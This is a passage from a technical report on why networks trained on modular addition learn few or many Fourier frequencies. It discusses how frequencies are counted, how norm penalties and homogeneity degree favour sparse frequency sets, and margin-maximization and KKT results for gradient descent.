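| Morwani and colleagues, 71 | One, ReLU | One-hot | Gradient descent, L2 penalty 10⁻⁴ | 100% | 35 of 35 |
| Morwani and colleagues, 71 | One, square | One-hot | Gradient descent, L2,3 penalty 10⁻⁴ | 100% | 35 of 35 |
| *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, commutative groups | One, square | One-hot | Projected gradient flow, fixed weight norms | 100% | Spread evenly over all |

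### Partial exceptions

In the table, all the networks with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer ended up with more than a handful of frequencies, while those with an embedding used far fewer than all the available frequencies. Some runs fit this pattern only loosely.

Among networks with an embedding, the highest counts come from runs in which Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. They found eight or nine key frequencies when each neuron had a 20% chance of being off, and five to seven when the chance was 50%. The embeddings were also no longer concentrated on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suspect that dropout forces a network to keep redundant copies of its computation, and that these runs were too short. The networks with 20% dropout still had test losses between 0.2 and 0.5, so their counts might have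 changed with more training.

McCracken and colleagues occasionally found networks that used a single frequency, but only at the edge of the range of training settings that worked.

For small moduli, a network that uses every frequency is hard to distinguish from one that uses only a few. Addition modulo 7 has three frequencies, so a network that uses "a handful" may use all of them. At p = 23, the gap between all 11 frequencies and three or four is still much smaller than the gap between 56 and five at p = 113.

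### How researchers count frequencies

A frequency can be present in a network's weights without contributing much to its answers, so the number of frequencies counted depends on the method. Researchers usually measure the strength of each frequency in the weights, assign each neuron to its strongest frequency, or remove frequencies and observe the effect.

Nanda and colleagues counted the frequencies with non-negligible strength in the matrix from neurons to logits. This gave five for their main network, while the embedding would have given six. The count is more doubtful for the run trained on 80% of the pairs, where they list only frequencies 38 and 41. Cosines at the listed frequencies explained 64% of the variance in that run's logits, compared with 91% to 99% in the runs trained on other shares of the data from 40% to 90%. By a calculation for this report, two cosines of height one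 at frequencies 38 and 41 also have a logit gap of only 0.15. The network probably used something that the count missed.

One way to count the frequencies a network uses is to assign each neuron to its strongest frequency. This can make a network appear to use every frequency when it doesn't, because even random weights have a strongest frequency. If 256 untrained neurons fell at random into 48 frequency groups, an average of only 0.2 groups would be empty (original calculation). Researchers who use this method also need to check that each neuron has learned a wave.

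Swaroop checked this with a periodicity score, which divides a neuron's strongest Fourier component by the average component. Random weights score 2 to 3, while a pure wave modulo 97 would score 48. Most neurons scored above 7.5, and Swaroop called these structured. Any threshold between 6 and 9 gave nearly the same groups. Switching off all the unstructured neurons changed the accuracy by only 0.0004 on average.

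A neuron at the 7.5 threshold is still far from a pure wave. It has at most 62% of its Fourier power at its strongest frequency, by an original calculation. Swaroop's stronger evidence comes from replacing all of each neuron's weights with ideal waves that had the neuron's measured frequency and phases. The rebuilt networks were more than 99.9% accurate on held-out pairs, whereas the same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1%, the level of guessing. The trained networks therefore compute with the measured frequencies and phases, which are not remnants of the random initialization.

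The periodicity score also ignores the size of the weights. When Swaroop trained networks with squared activation, about 120 of the 256 neurons (47%) ended up dead, with input weights of practically zero. An average of 151 neurons still passed the threshold, so roughly 15 of them must have been dead. Counting dead neurons could add frequencies that have no effect on the output.

Swaroop found that the ReLU neurons' input weights looked more like square waves than smooth cosines, staying near a high or a low value and changing quickly between the two. A square wave of frequency k also contains weaker waves at 3k and 5k. In wider networks, these reached 22% and 7% of the main wave's strength, so counting frequencies with a low threshold could give three where the network had learned one.

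In about a quarter of McCracken and colleagues' runs, some neurons combined several frequencies. One network modulo 91 had three groups of neurons with a single frequency each (35, 25 and 8), and a fourth group of four neurons that mixed 7, 14, 21, 28, 35 and 42. The count is three if the mixed neurons are left out, four if they are assigned to their strongest frequency (42), or eight if every frequency is included. Removing the fourth group barely changed the accuracy, which favours a count of three. McCracken and colleagues warn that their histograms of mixed frequencies are approximate.

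The result of ablating frequencies depends on whether one measures loss or accuracy. A single clean cosine is enough to get every answer right, so a network that uses all frequencies could lose most of them without making a mistake. Its loss would rise long before its accuracy fell, because the gap between the correct logit and the others would shrink.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that two networks trained modulo 31 relied on a small set of the 15 available frequencies. The paper ranks the frequencies by their power in the first-layer weights, keeps or removes the top k, and measures test accuracy. As a control, it repeats this with randomly chosen frequencies, averaging over 20 draws. These measurements identify which frequencies matter most for accuracy, but high accuracy with a few frequencies doesn't mean the others are absent.

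Removing one frequency at a time could also suggest that no frequency is necessary, if the remaining ones can make up for any single loss. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, studied networks that read their inputs one after another. These networks used a sparse set of frequencies but were robust to the removal of individual ones.

These problems can shift a count by a few frequencies, but they cannot explain the difference between five and 56. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the 51 other frequencies together made up less than 0.55% of the norm of the matrix from neurons to logits, and removing them lowered the loss.

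### Which differences between the networks matter

The studies differ in so many ways that comparing two rows of the table usually cannot isolate a cause, but the table does rule out some simple explanations. Neither training on 30% of the pairs nor using AdamW with a weight decay of 1 is enough to produce a small count, because Swaroop's networks had both and used frequencies across the whole range. ReLU alone does not explain the difference either, since some ReLU networks have small counts and others have full coverage.

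The penalty strengths in the table are not directly comparable. A standard L2 penalty becomes part of the gradient, which Adam then rescales separately for each weight, while AdamW applies weight decay without this rescaling. A weight decay of 1 in one study is therefore not 100,000 times as strong as an L2 penalty of 10⁻⁵ in another.

The best evidence about architecture is the comparison by McCracken and colleagues, which kept the optimizer, penalty, width of each hidden layer and share of pairs the same. It shows that adding an embedding or a second hidden layer is enough to reduce the count under those settings. But an embedding changes several things at once, and two of them can be largely ruled out as the cause:

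- **Limited space.** Each frequency needs two dimensions of the embedding, one for a cosine and one for a sine. All 33 frequencies of modulus 66 would take up 66 of the 128 dimensions, and all 56 frequencies of modulus 113 would take up 112. The embeddings had room for every frequency.
- **Shared weights.** An embedding represents a and b with the same set of vectors, whereas a one-hot network can learn separate weights for each. However, He and colleagues also applied the same first-layer weights to both numbers, and their network used all 11 frequencies.

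An embedding or a second hidden layer makes two other changes that could be the cause. It raises the homogeneity degree, so the same L2 penalty may favour a different max-margin solution, and a network with few frequencies could be close to that solution. It also adds a layer of trained weights, which may alter how frequencies grow and compete, so training could stop at one solution even though a better one exists.

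The published counts don't distinguish between these two explanations, because the networks in the table with an embedding or extra hidden layers all used ReLU, and none had a penalty matched to their higher degree. A more informative experiment would train the same embedding network with an L2 penalty and with a penalty whose exponent matches the network's degree, then compare the frequencies and normalized margins.

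## How the penalized norm changes the predicted number of frequencies

The theorem of Morwani and colleagues measures a network's size by its L2,3 norm, whereas ordinary weight decay penalizes the L2 norm. Tian, in *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, calls the L2,3 norm "a special regularization", and standard optimizers do not apply it. The choice of norm matters because the two norms don't always favour the same networks. Under the L2 norm, a network may do better by spreading its computation over all frequencies or by concentrating it on a few, depending on the homogeneity degree.

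### The smallest penalty for one neuron

Part of a network's L2 norm only reflects how each neuron divides its weights between its input side and its output side. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights leaves every logit unchanged. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, use this freedom to find the smallest penalty with which a neuron can do its job:

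1. Let x be the L2 norm of the neuron's input weights and y the L2 norm of its output weights. Rescaling turns x into cx and y into y/c, so the product s = xy stays the same. This product is the neuron's strength.
2. Half the sum of squares, (x² + y²)/2, is never smaller than xy. The two are equal only when x = y.
3. In a network with the smallest possible penalty, every neuron therefore has x = y, and half the sum of all squared weights is the sum of the neurons' strengths.

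For example, a neuron with x = 4 and y = 1 has strength 4 and a penalty of 8.5. If we rescale it to x = y = 2, it computes the same function with a penalty of 4.

Savarese and colleagues state this for networks with one output, but modular addition needs p outputs. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues, 2023) gives the version for many outputs, in which y is the length of the neuron's vector of output weights. It also shows that this penalty encourages neurons that contribute to every output. An original calculation for p = 113 illustrates how much sharing a neuron across outputs reduces the penalty. A neuron whose output weights form a cosine wave of height one has an output vector of length 7.5. If 113 separate neurons with the same input weights each supplied one point of the wave, their output norms would add up to about 72.

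Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, point out that a sum of unsquared norms is the same penalty as in the group lasso, a statistical method known for setting many groups of weights to exactly zero. They call this the "secret sparsity" of weight decay. The ReLU networks that Morwani and colleagues trained with weight decay used every frequency, even though this sparsity might seem to imply that they would use few.

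A penalty linear in strength doesn't change when a neuron is split into weaker ones with the same direction. One neuron of strength 1 adds the same penalty as ten of strength 0.1. The penalty removes neurons that the network doesn't need, but it isn't lower for a few strong neurons than for many weak ones. It also doesn't guarantee that the number of neurons will be small. For networks with one output, Savarese and colleagues note that some optimal network has at most one more neuron than there are training examples, but for a complete addition table that bound would still be in the thousands.

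### Why a higher degree favours concentration

With the squared activation, the penalty is no longer linear in a neuron's strength. Kulick, Petrosyan and Tang (2026) work out the general case in *Layerwise Decoupling for Stable Structured Sparsification of Fully Connected Layers*, as part of a method for removing neurons from trained networks. For an activation that raises its input to the power q, a neuron's strength is s = x^q y, and the smallest value of x² + y² for a given s is proportional to s^(2/(q+1)). The penalty is therefore proportional to s for ReLU (q = 1) and to s^(2/3) for the squared activation (q = 2).

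In the squared case, the minimum occurs when x² is twice y², which agrees with the equal split between u, v and w in Morwani and colleagues' theorem.

When the penalty grows as a power of strength below one, splitting strength across more neurons increases the total penalty. If n equal neurons share a strength of 1, their total penalty is n^(1/3), so eight neurons have twice the penalty of one. The L2,3 norm removes this effect because a neuron of strength s has a norm proportional to s^(1/3), and the cube of that norm is proportional to s. The L2,3 penalty thus treats squared-activation neurons the way ordinary weight decay treats ReLU neurons.

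Depth has a similar effect to the squared activation. Savarese and colleagues studied networks made of many parallel deep ReLU subnetworks that share no weights. With L layers of weights in each subnetwork, the L2 penalty on a subnetwork of strength s becomes proportional to s^(2/L). This again comes from balancing the layers, because if the strength is a product of L factors, the sum of their squares has its minimum, L × s^(2/L), when the factors are equal. Two layers give the linear penalty, three give a power of 2/3 and four give a square root. The penalty therefore favours a few strong subnetworks more as their depth increases.

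They compare this with an earlier result on linear convolutional networks, which have no activation function and apply the same weights at every position. In those networks, the power 2/L applies to the Fourier components of the function the network computes, so weight decay favours functions with few frequencies. Depth has no such effect in fully connected linear networks, where every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next.

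A trainable embedding adds a third factor to a ReLU network for modular addition. All neurons that use frequency k can share one cosine and sine in the embedding, but each new frequency needs its own pair. Ten neurons on one frequency therefore add less to the penalized norm than ten neurons on ten frequencies. A one-hot network has no such shared part, so using fewer frequencies doesn't reduce its norm in this way.

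The table shows how the smallest penalty grows with the strength s. For one-hot networks with one hidden layer, s is the strength of a neuron. For the other networks, it is the strength of everything used for one frequency, assuming that frequencies share no weights.

| Network | Penalized norm | Degree ν | Penalty grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot, one hidden ReLU layer | L2 | 2 | s |
| One-hot, squared activation | L2,3 | 3 | s |
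| One-hot, squared activation | L2 | 3 | s^(2/3) |
| Embedding, one hidden ReLU layer | L2 | 3 | s^(2/3) |
| One-hot, two hidden ReLU layers | L2 | 3 | s^(2/3) |
| Embedding, squared activation | L2 | 5 | s^(2/5) |

### The cost of a set of frequencies

The calculations in the rest of this subsection are original. They combine the power law with the logit gap to estimate which set of frequencies needs the least weight. Suppose each frequency has its own subnetwork of degree ν that produces a clean cosine in the logits.

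1. Multiplying all of a subnetwork's weights by t multiplies the height of its cosine by t^ν and its squared norm by t². A cosine of height A therefore needs a squared norm proportional to A^(2/ν).
2. If K frequencies have cosines of height A and their logit gap at height one is Δ, the network's margin is AΔ. A margin of 1 requires A = 1/Δ.
3. The K subnetworks together need a squared norm proportional to K/Δ^(2/ν).

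A set is better when this last quantity is smaller. Adding frequencies increases both K and Δ, and the degree ν determines which increase matters more. The quantity can be compared only between sets at the same degree, because the factor of proportionality changes with ν.

For p = 13, there are only six frequencies, so it is possible to find the best set of each size:

| Frequencies | Logit gap | Cost at ν = 2 | Cost at ν = 3 | Cost at ν = 4 |
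|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.11 | 8.73 | 4.24 | 2.95 |
| 1, 5 | 1.31 | 1.53 | 1.67 | 1.75 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 2.35 | 1.28 | 1.70 | 1.96 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.40 | 1.18 | 1.77 | 2.17 |
| Any five | 4.53 | 1.10 | 1.83 | 2.35 |
| All six | 6.50 | 0.92 | 1.72 | 2.35 |

At degree 2, every additional frequency lowers the penalty, and the full set has by far the lowest. At degree 3, the pair {1, 5} has the lowest penalty, but the full set's is only 3% higher. At degree 4, the full set's penalty is 35% higher than the pair's. A single frequency is never best because its gap is so small.

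The result at degree 2 holds for every prime p and doesn't assume that the cosines have equal heights. A cosine of height A puts the correct answer ahead of the wrong answers by Ap/(p−1) on average. The margin is the smallest lead, which cannot exceed the average, so it is at most p/(p−1) times the sum of the heights, whichever frequencies the network uses. At degree 2 the penalty equals that sum. Only the full set of frequencies with equal heights reaches the limit, because only then do all wrong answers tie.

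Above degree 2, unequal heights cannot make the full set of frequencies optimal either. Suppose a network uses every frequency but its wrong answers don't all tie. Then some shift of height between frequencies leaves the leads over the closest wrong answers unchanged. The penalty A^(2/ν) is concave in A, so shifting in at least one of the two directions lowers the total. The shift can continue until another wrong answer ties or a frequency disappears. The solution with the smallest penalty is therefore either the full set with equal heights or a set that leaves out at least one frequency. For smaller sets, unequal heights might reduce the penalty below the values in the table, so the comparison is, if anything, too favourable to the full set.

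At degree 3, the cost rises from 1.67 for two frequencies to 1.83 for five, then falls to 1.72 for all six. The full set is a local optimum in this model, at any degree. The sum of the heights is smallest at the full set, so small changes in the heights that preserve the margin must increase the sum. Starting from equal heights, a small increase in the sum also increases the cost. A network that already uses all frequencies equally would therefore have to pass through higher-cost solutions to reach a lower-cost one with few frequencies.

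### How few frequencies give a useful gap

For larger moduli, whether a small set is cheaper depends on how large a gap it can have. McCracken and colleagues address this in their Theorem 4.7, which concerns frequencies chosen at random. Let n be the modulus, m the number of frequencies, δ the required gap as a share of m, and ρ a probability, with δ and ρ between 0 and 1. The theorem states that if

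m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

then with probability at least ρ, the correct answer leads every wrong one by more than δm. The modulus appears only inside a logarithm, so a much larger modulus requires only a few more frequencies.

The proof uses the fact that a wrong answer d steps from the correct one can score almost as high only if nearly all the cosines are near their peaks there, which happens when fd/n is close to a whole number for nearly every frequency f. Some distance always meets this condition when there is only one frequency, but this is unlikely when there are many random frequencies. McCracken and colleagues estimate the probability by treating the m fractions f/n as a random point in an m-dimensional cube and adding up the volumes of the regions where some wrong answer scores too close to the correct one.

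The proof is heuristic. It replaces 1 − cos x with x²/2, which is accurate for small angles but too large for others. At half a turn, the true value is 2 and the approximation gives 4.9. This makes the estimated gaps larger than the real ones.

With p = 113, δ = 1/2 and ρ = 1/2, the formula requires more than 11.3 frequencies. A random set of twelve frequencies should then have at least an even chance of a gap above 6, so at least one such set should exist.

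An original calculation confirms that such sets exist without relying on the approximation. The 14 frequencies 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 14, 15, 16, 28, 30, 32, 49, 53 and 56 have a gap of 10.38. Removing a frequency lowers the lead over any wrong answer by at most 2, so any 12 of these 14 have a gap of more than 6. (Apart from their signs, the 14 numbers are the fourth powers modulo 113. Multiplying the set by any number gives one of only four sets, so there are just four different wrong logits to check.)

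The next table applies the cost formula to p = 113 and includes the five key frequencies of the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed. The costs are again original calculations.

| Frequencies | Logit gap | Cost at ν = 2 | Cost at ν = 3 | Cost at ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.0015 | 647 | 74.8 | 25.4 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 (transformer) | 2.41 | 2.07 | 2.78 | 3.22 |
| 1, 4, 7, 16, 28, 30, 49 | 4.47 | 1.57 | 2.58 | 3.31 |
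| Twelve with a gap above 6 | > 6 | < 2.00 | < 3.63 | < 4.90 |
| The 14 listed above | 10.38 | 1.35 | 2.94 | 4.35 |
| All 56 | 56.5 | 0.99 | 3.80 | 7.45 |

At degree 2, the full set of 56 frequencies still requires the least squared norm. At degree 3, all the sets of five to 14 frequencies require less than the full set, and the set of seven requires 32% less. At degree 4, the transformer's five frequencies require less than half as much as the full set.

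In the theorem's setting, the transformer's five frequencies could reach only 48% of the maximum margin. Under the L2 norm at degree 3, however, they give a normalized margin 60% larger than that of the full set of frequencies.

The advantage of small sets increases with the modulus p. For the full set, the penalty is roughly (p/2)^(1−2/ν), which grows as the cube root of p at degree 3 and as the square root at degree 4. If the number of frequencies and the gap both grow in proportion to log p, as Theorem 4.7 suggests, the penalty grows only as a power of log p. Within this model, a small set therefore has a lower penalty at any degree above 2 once p is large enough.

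McCracken and colleagues use the theorem to explain why their frequency counts grow logarithmically. For δ ≈ 0.156 and ρ = 1/2, the condition becomes m > ln n, which fits their average count of 4.5 at modulus 91. But they write that it isn't clear which values of δ and ρ describe a real network, and δ = 1/2 would more than double the required number of frequencies. The agreement therefore supports logarithmic growth more than the specific value of 4.5.

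The theorem also doesn't explain why a network would stop at a small number of frequencies, since more frequencies always allow a larger gap. A penalty that grows with the number of frequencies would explain this, and also why one-hot ReLU networks with one hidden layer, which have degree 2, don't stop at a small number.

### How well the assumptions hold

The formula for the penalized norm doesn't depend on which frequencies the network uses. This is exact for a prime modulus p and the complete addition table. If we relabel every number a as ka modulo p, the addition table stays the same, but a wave of frequency 1 becomes a wave of frequency k. Relabelling only rearranges the weights, so the norm doesn't change. With a composite modulus, frequencies that share a factor with the modulus differ from the others because they give the same score to several answers.

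The assumption that frequencies don't share weights is more questionable, although it is reasonable for an embedding followed by one hidden layer. Savarese and colleagues recall that penalizing the squared entries of two multiplied matrices amounts to penalizing the nuclear norm of their product, which is the sum of its singular values. This applies to the product of the embedding and the first hidden layer. If every neuron uses a single frequency, that product splits into one block per frequency, with separate neurons and perpendicular waves. Its nuclear norm is then the sum of the blocks' nuclear norms, so sharing directions in the embedding would not reduce the penalty (original derivation). The argument fails if neurons mix frequencies or if the penalty doesn't cover the embedding.

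With two or more hidden layers, the assumption is much less secure. A neuron in the second layer can combine the outputs of neurons with several different frequencies. McCracken and colleagues observed such combinations in their networks, whose later layers they could describe as sums of waves of all the frequencies in the first layer. If one set of neurons can serve several frequencies, adding a frequency may increase the penalized norm by less than the formula predicts.

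Savarese and colleagues leave open whether their result for parallel subnetworks extends to fully connected ReLU networks. They fitted ten data points with networks of two, three and four hidden layers, each with 100 neurons. All the networks found functions that were also optimal for one hidden layer, so depth made no apparent difference. They call the example anecdotal, and fitting a curve through ten points is very different from modular addition, but the result is evidence against applying the power 2/L to every deep network. Parhi and Nowak have a formula for weight decay in fully connected deep networks, but it shows only that the penalty favours few active connections between neurons and does not give a number of frequencies.

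ReLU networks also don't produce clean cosines. Swaroop's networks, for example, contain harmonics, which can sharpen the peak at the correct answer. If the harmonic at 3k reached the logits at 22% of the main cosine's height, its largest share in Swaroop's input weights, the gap of a single frequency at p = 113 would triple, from 0.0015 to 0.0046 (original calculation). That is still far too small for one frequency to be competitive. For sets of several frequencies, harmonics could raise or lower the norm needed for a given gap, because they increase the gap but also add to the norm. The calculation for clean cosines therefore doesn't prove that full coverage is optimal for one-hot ReLU networks, even though it matches what happens in training.

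For the squared activation, the cosines are clean only if enough neurons share a frequency for the unwanted waves to cancel. A penalty proportional to s^(2/3) discourages this sharing, because dividing a frequency's strength among more neurons increases the penalty. The best network under the L2 norm might therefore use fewer neurons and leave some unwanted waves uncancelled, a trade-off that the formula cannot represent.

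Transformers fit the model least well. Attention uses a softmax, so scaling the weights changes how much attention each input receives, and the logits don't grow as a fixed power of the scale. Residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, create paths of different lengths through the network. A transformer therefore has no single degree. Information about a and b passes through at least six weight matrices to reach the logits: the embedding, two in the attention layer, two around the hidden neurons and one that produces the logits. As a rough analogy, if the attention stayed fixed, this path would have degree 6, and the formula would favour few frequencies even more strongly than at degree 4.

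### What trained networks show so far

The norm formula matches the main pattern in the published counts. One-hot ReLU networks of degree 2 use nearly every frequency, while networks use few once an embedding or a second hidden layer raises the degree to 3. The counts decline further with more layers, though by less, and the formula predicts the direction of this change too. McCracken and colleagues ask whether very different training dynamics might cause the drop. Another possible explanation is that, with a trainable embedding, a network with few frequencies may need the least weight.

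This is a hypothesis, and some observations don't fit it easily. The transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained with dropout instead of weight decay also left out most frequencies, so a small count doesn't require an L2 penalty, at least in transformers. The formula also compares the best possible solutions and doesn't describe which one training finds. If the full set is a local optimum, a network could remain there even when a smaller set has a lower penalized norm. A network could also end up with few frequencies for reasons unrelated to the norm.

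McCracken and colleagues measured how the margin of networks with an embedding depends on the number of frequencies they had learned. Networks with a single frequency had an average margin of 2.82, and the margin increased with each additional frequency. These margins are averaged over all inputs and are not normalized, so testing the formula would also require the networks' norms.

The squared activation offers a better test than ReLU because it lets one-hot networks have degree 3 without an embedding or a second hidden layer. The only change needed to Morwani and colleagues' setup would be to replace the L2,3 penalty.

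Tian trained squared-activation networks with weight decay, and they learned every frequency. In one example with modulus 7 and 20 neurons, each of the three frequencies had six neurons. About 95% of the trained solutions matched Tian's theoretical constructions, which use four or six neurons per frequency. But Tian used a squared-error loss, which requires the network to output specific values rather than just score the correct answer highest. Once the mean is subtracted, the target is a single spike at the correct answer, which contains every frequency equally. By Tian's loss formula, a missing frequency leaves an error of at least 2/p, or 0.29 for p = 7, compared with 0.86 for a network that outputs only zeros (original calculation). The network therefore needs every frequency to fit the data, whatever norm it minimizes, whereas with cross-entropy, leaving out a frequency only reduces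 the margin.

Swaroop's squared-activation networks, trained with ordinary weight decay, had many dead neurons, as one would expect from a penalty that increases with splitting. But the number of dead neurons doesn't determine how many frequencies the surviving neurons use.

For the modulus 71 that Morwani and colleagues used, the seven frequencies 1, 20, 23, 26, 30, 32 and 34 have a logit gap of 5.30. Under the L2,3 norm, they could reach only 75% of the maximum margin. Under the L2 norm, the cost formula gives them a cost of 2.30, compared with 3.24 for all 35 frequencies, so their normalized margin is 67% larger than that of the full set (original calculations). If the same squared-activation network kept all 35 frequencies at equal strength after a switch from the L2,3 penalty to ordinary weight decay, either the formula would be wrong or training would have missed a solution with a considerably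 larger margin.

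## What gradient descent is proved to reach

The previous section compares the best networks for given sets of frequencies, but training could end at a worse one. For homogeneous networks trained without weight decay, gradient descent provably approaches a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the max-margin problem. At a KKT point, no small change to the weights lowers the norm to first order while preserving the margin. Every max-margin solution is a KKT point, but some KKT points have much smaller margins.

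### From a low loss to a fixed direction

Lyu and Li proved most of this result. Their theorem requires a homogeneous network and a loss with an exponential tail, such as cross-entropy. It also requires the loss summed over all training examples to fall below ln 2, or about 0.69, at some point in training. The network then gets every training example right, because a wrong answer gives the correct one a probability of at most one half, and so a loss of at least ln 2. For the complete table modulo 113, the threshold corresponds to an average loss of 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per example (original calculation).

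Lyu and Li prove that after this moment, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases. For the exponential loss, a simpler relative of cross-entropy, this smoothed margin is log(1/L)/‖θ‖^ν, where L is the summed loss and ‖θ‖ is the L2 norm of the weights. With N training examples, it differs from the normalized margin by at most log N/‖θ‖^ν, which shrinks to zero because the norm grows without limit. The normalized margin therefore converges, though slowly, and any direction the weights approach is the direction of a KKT point.

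For ReLU networks, the proof covers only gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps. For smooth activations such as the square, it also covers ordinary gradient descent with a small enough learning rate.

Lyu and Li did not show that the weights converge to a single direction, and they give a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction keeps circling forever under gradient flow. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, rule this out for homogeneous networks built from standard operations such as matrix products and ReLU. They show that the normalized weights θ/‖θ‖ trace a path of finite length, so they must converge. Their proof is for two-class problems and applies to networks of any width. The only condition on the starting weights is that their loss is low enough.

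Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *ImpMIA*, write out the KKT conditions for more than two classes. For modular addition, let m(a,b,c) be the correct answer's logit on the pair (a,b) minus the logit of the wrong answer c. The max-margin problem is to minimize ½‖θ‖² while keeping every m(a,b,c) at 1 or more. At p = 71, that makes 352,870 constraints. A network is a KKT point if there are numbers μ(a,b,c), called multipliers, that satisfy three conditions:

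1. Every m(a,b,c) is at least 1, and every μ(a,b,c) is at least 0.
2. The weights are a weighted sum of gradients, θ = Σ μ(a,b,c) ∇m(a,b,c).
3. μ(a,b,c) is 0 wherever m(a,b,c) is greater than 1.

Only the wrong answers that come closest to the correct one therefore contribute to the sum.

Golbari and colleagues note that training with weight decay leads to the same equations. An original derivation shows how this works for an L2 penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² added to the average cross-entropy loss. Where the gradient of the penalized loss is zero, the weights satisfy the second condition, with μ(a,b,c) equal to the probability the network gives the wrong answer c, divided by λN. The third condition holds only approximately, because the network gives every wrong answer a nonzero probability. The approximation improves as weight decay gets weaker.

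### Why a KKT point can have a small margin

In linear classification, every KKT point is a max-margin solution. Lyu and Li point out that this is not true of deep networks. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) constructs cases in which gradient flow ends at a KKT point that is not even a local optimum.

Their simplest case is a network with two inputs and the output w₁v₁x₁ + w₂v₂x₂. The only training example is x = (1, 2), whose output should be positive. Suppose training starts with w₁ = v₁ = 1 and w₂ = v₂ = 0. The gradient for w₂ is proportional to v₂ and the gradient for v₂ is proportional to w₂, so both stay at zero. After training, rescaling the network to a margin of 1 gives w₁ = v₁ = 1 and a squared norm of 2.

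The second input is larger, so using it gives the same margin with a smaller norm. With w₂ = v₂ = √(1/2) and the other weights at zero, the margin is still 1 but the squared norm is only 1. The endpoint is not a local optimum either. For any small ε > 0, the weights w₁ = v₁ = √(1−ε) and w₂ = v₂ = √(ε/2) keep the margin at 1 and reduce the squared norm to 2 − ε. The endpoint still satisfies the KKT conditions, because the second condition only requires w₂ and v₂, which are zero there, to equal gradients that are also zero.

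Starting with weights of exactly zero is unusual, but Vardi and colleagues also found a failure that can follow from random initialization. They train two ReLU neurons on the inputs (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), which should both get a positive output. If one neuron starts out active on both inputs with a positive output weight, and the other is active on neither, the inactive neuron gets no gradient. Its weights stay fixed while the active neuron's grow without limit, so its share of the network's total norm shrinks to zero. When the limiting network is scaled to output 1 on both inputs, its squared norm is 8. Using one neuron for each input would need only 3.88, which would more than double the normalized margin. If all weight directions are equally likely at the start, this failure occurs with a probability of about 0.6% (original calculations). Other inputs can make the loss of margin arbitrarily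 large.

Vardi and colleagues also prove when the endpoint is at least locally optimal:

- In fully connected linear networks of any depth, it is a global optimum.
- In linear networks with one hidden layer and no shared weights, it is a global optimum if no hidden neuron ends with input weights of zero.
- In ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no shared weights, it is a local optimum if every hidden neuron receives a non-zero input on every training example. It may still not be a global optimum.

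For a one-hot ReLU network on modular addition, the last condition means that u_a + v_b is non-zero for every neuron and every training pair. A single dead neuron violates it. The theorems also apply only to networks with one output and do not cover the squared activation.

With three or more layers of weights, gradient flow may not reach a local optimum even when every neuron receives non-zero input. Vardi and colleagues show this with a three-layer version of the network above, the training example x = (1, 1) and all weights starting at 1. Gradient flow keeps the weights on the two inputs equal and needs a squared norm of 3.78 for a margin of 1. Using a single input would need only 3 (original calculations), so training can keep too many components as well as too few.

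In some problems, the KKT conditions alone determine the outcome. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, every KKT point of a certain leaky ReLU network has a linear decision boundary, regardless of width or initialization. (A leaky ReLU shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero.) Modular addition with one-hot inputs fails this condition as soon as two training pairs share a number, because their inner product is then 1, while each input's squared length is only 2.

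### When infinite width gives the largest margin

A stronger theorem holds for very wide networks of homogeneity degree 2. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer and infinitely many neurons. They prove that the limit of gradient flow is a global max-margin solution under these assumptions:

- The neurons' initial weights cover every possible direction, as they do with a Gaussian distribution.
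- The network is smooth and has degree 2.
- The task has two classes, and the loss has an exponential tail.
- The normalized distribution of neurons converges during training, and so does the relative influence of each training example. Chizat and Bach assume this and leave the proof open.

Coverage of every direction is essential. If all neurons start with identical weights, they remain identical, and the network usually misses the global optimum.

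The proof relies on degree 2, where a neuron's effect on the logits and its contribution to the squared norm both grow as the square of its size. Whether a neuron is worth enlarging therefore depends only on its direction. A neuron with a useful direction can outgrow the others however small it starts, and with infinite width, some neuron always starts near that direction.

For finite networks, Chizat and Bach prove only that the margin approaches its maximum as width and training time both go to infinity. They give no rate, so we can't tell from the theorem whether 500 neurons are enough. The version for standard ReLU networks, which are not smooth, needs a stronger assumption and a continuous distribution of inputs, but the inputs in an addition table are finite.

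The theorem is still the closest explanation we have for why the one-hot ReLU networks in Morwani et al. and He et al., each with about 500 neurons, used every frequency. These networks have degree 2, and in the previous section's model, using every frequency gives the lowest L2 penalty at that degree. Chizat and Bach's argument does not work for degree 3.

### Missing frequencies can satisfy the KKT conditions

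The derivation in this subsection is original and unpublished. It shows that a network with squared activation and one-hot inputs can leave out frequencies and still be a KKT point on the complete addition table.

1. **A dead neuron gets no gradient.** A neuron adds (u_a + v_b)² w_c to the logit of c. The derivative with respect to u_a or v_b is 2(u_a + v_b)w_c, and the derivative with respect to w_c is (u_a + v_b)². All of them are zero if the neuron's weights are zero. The second KKT condition then reads 0 = 0 for this neuron, and gradient descent cannot revive it.
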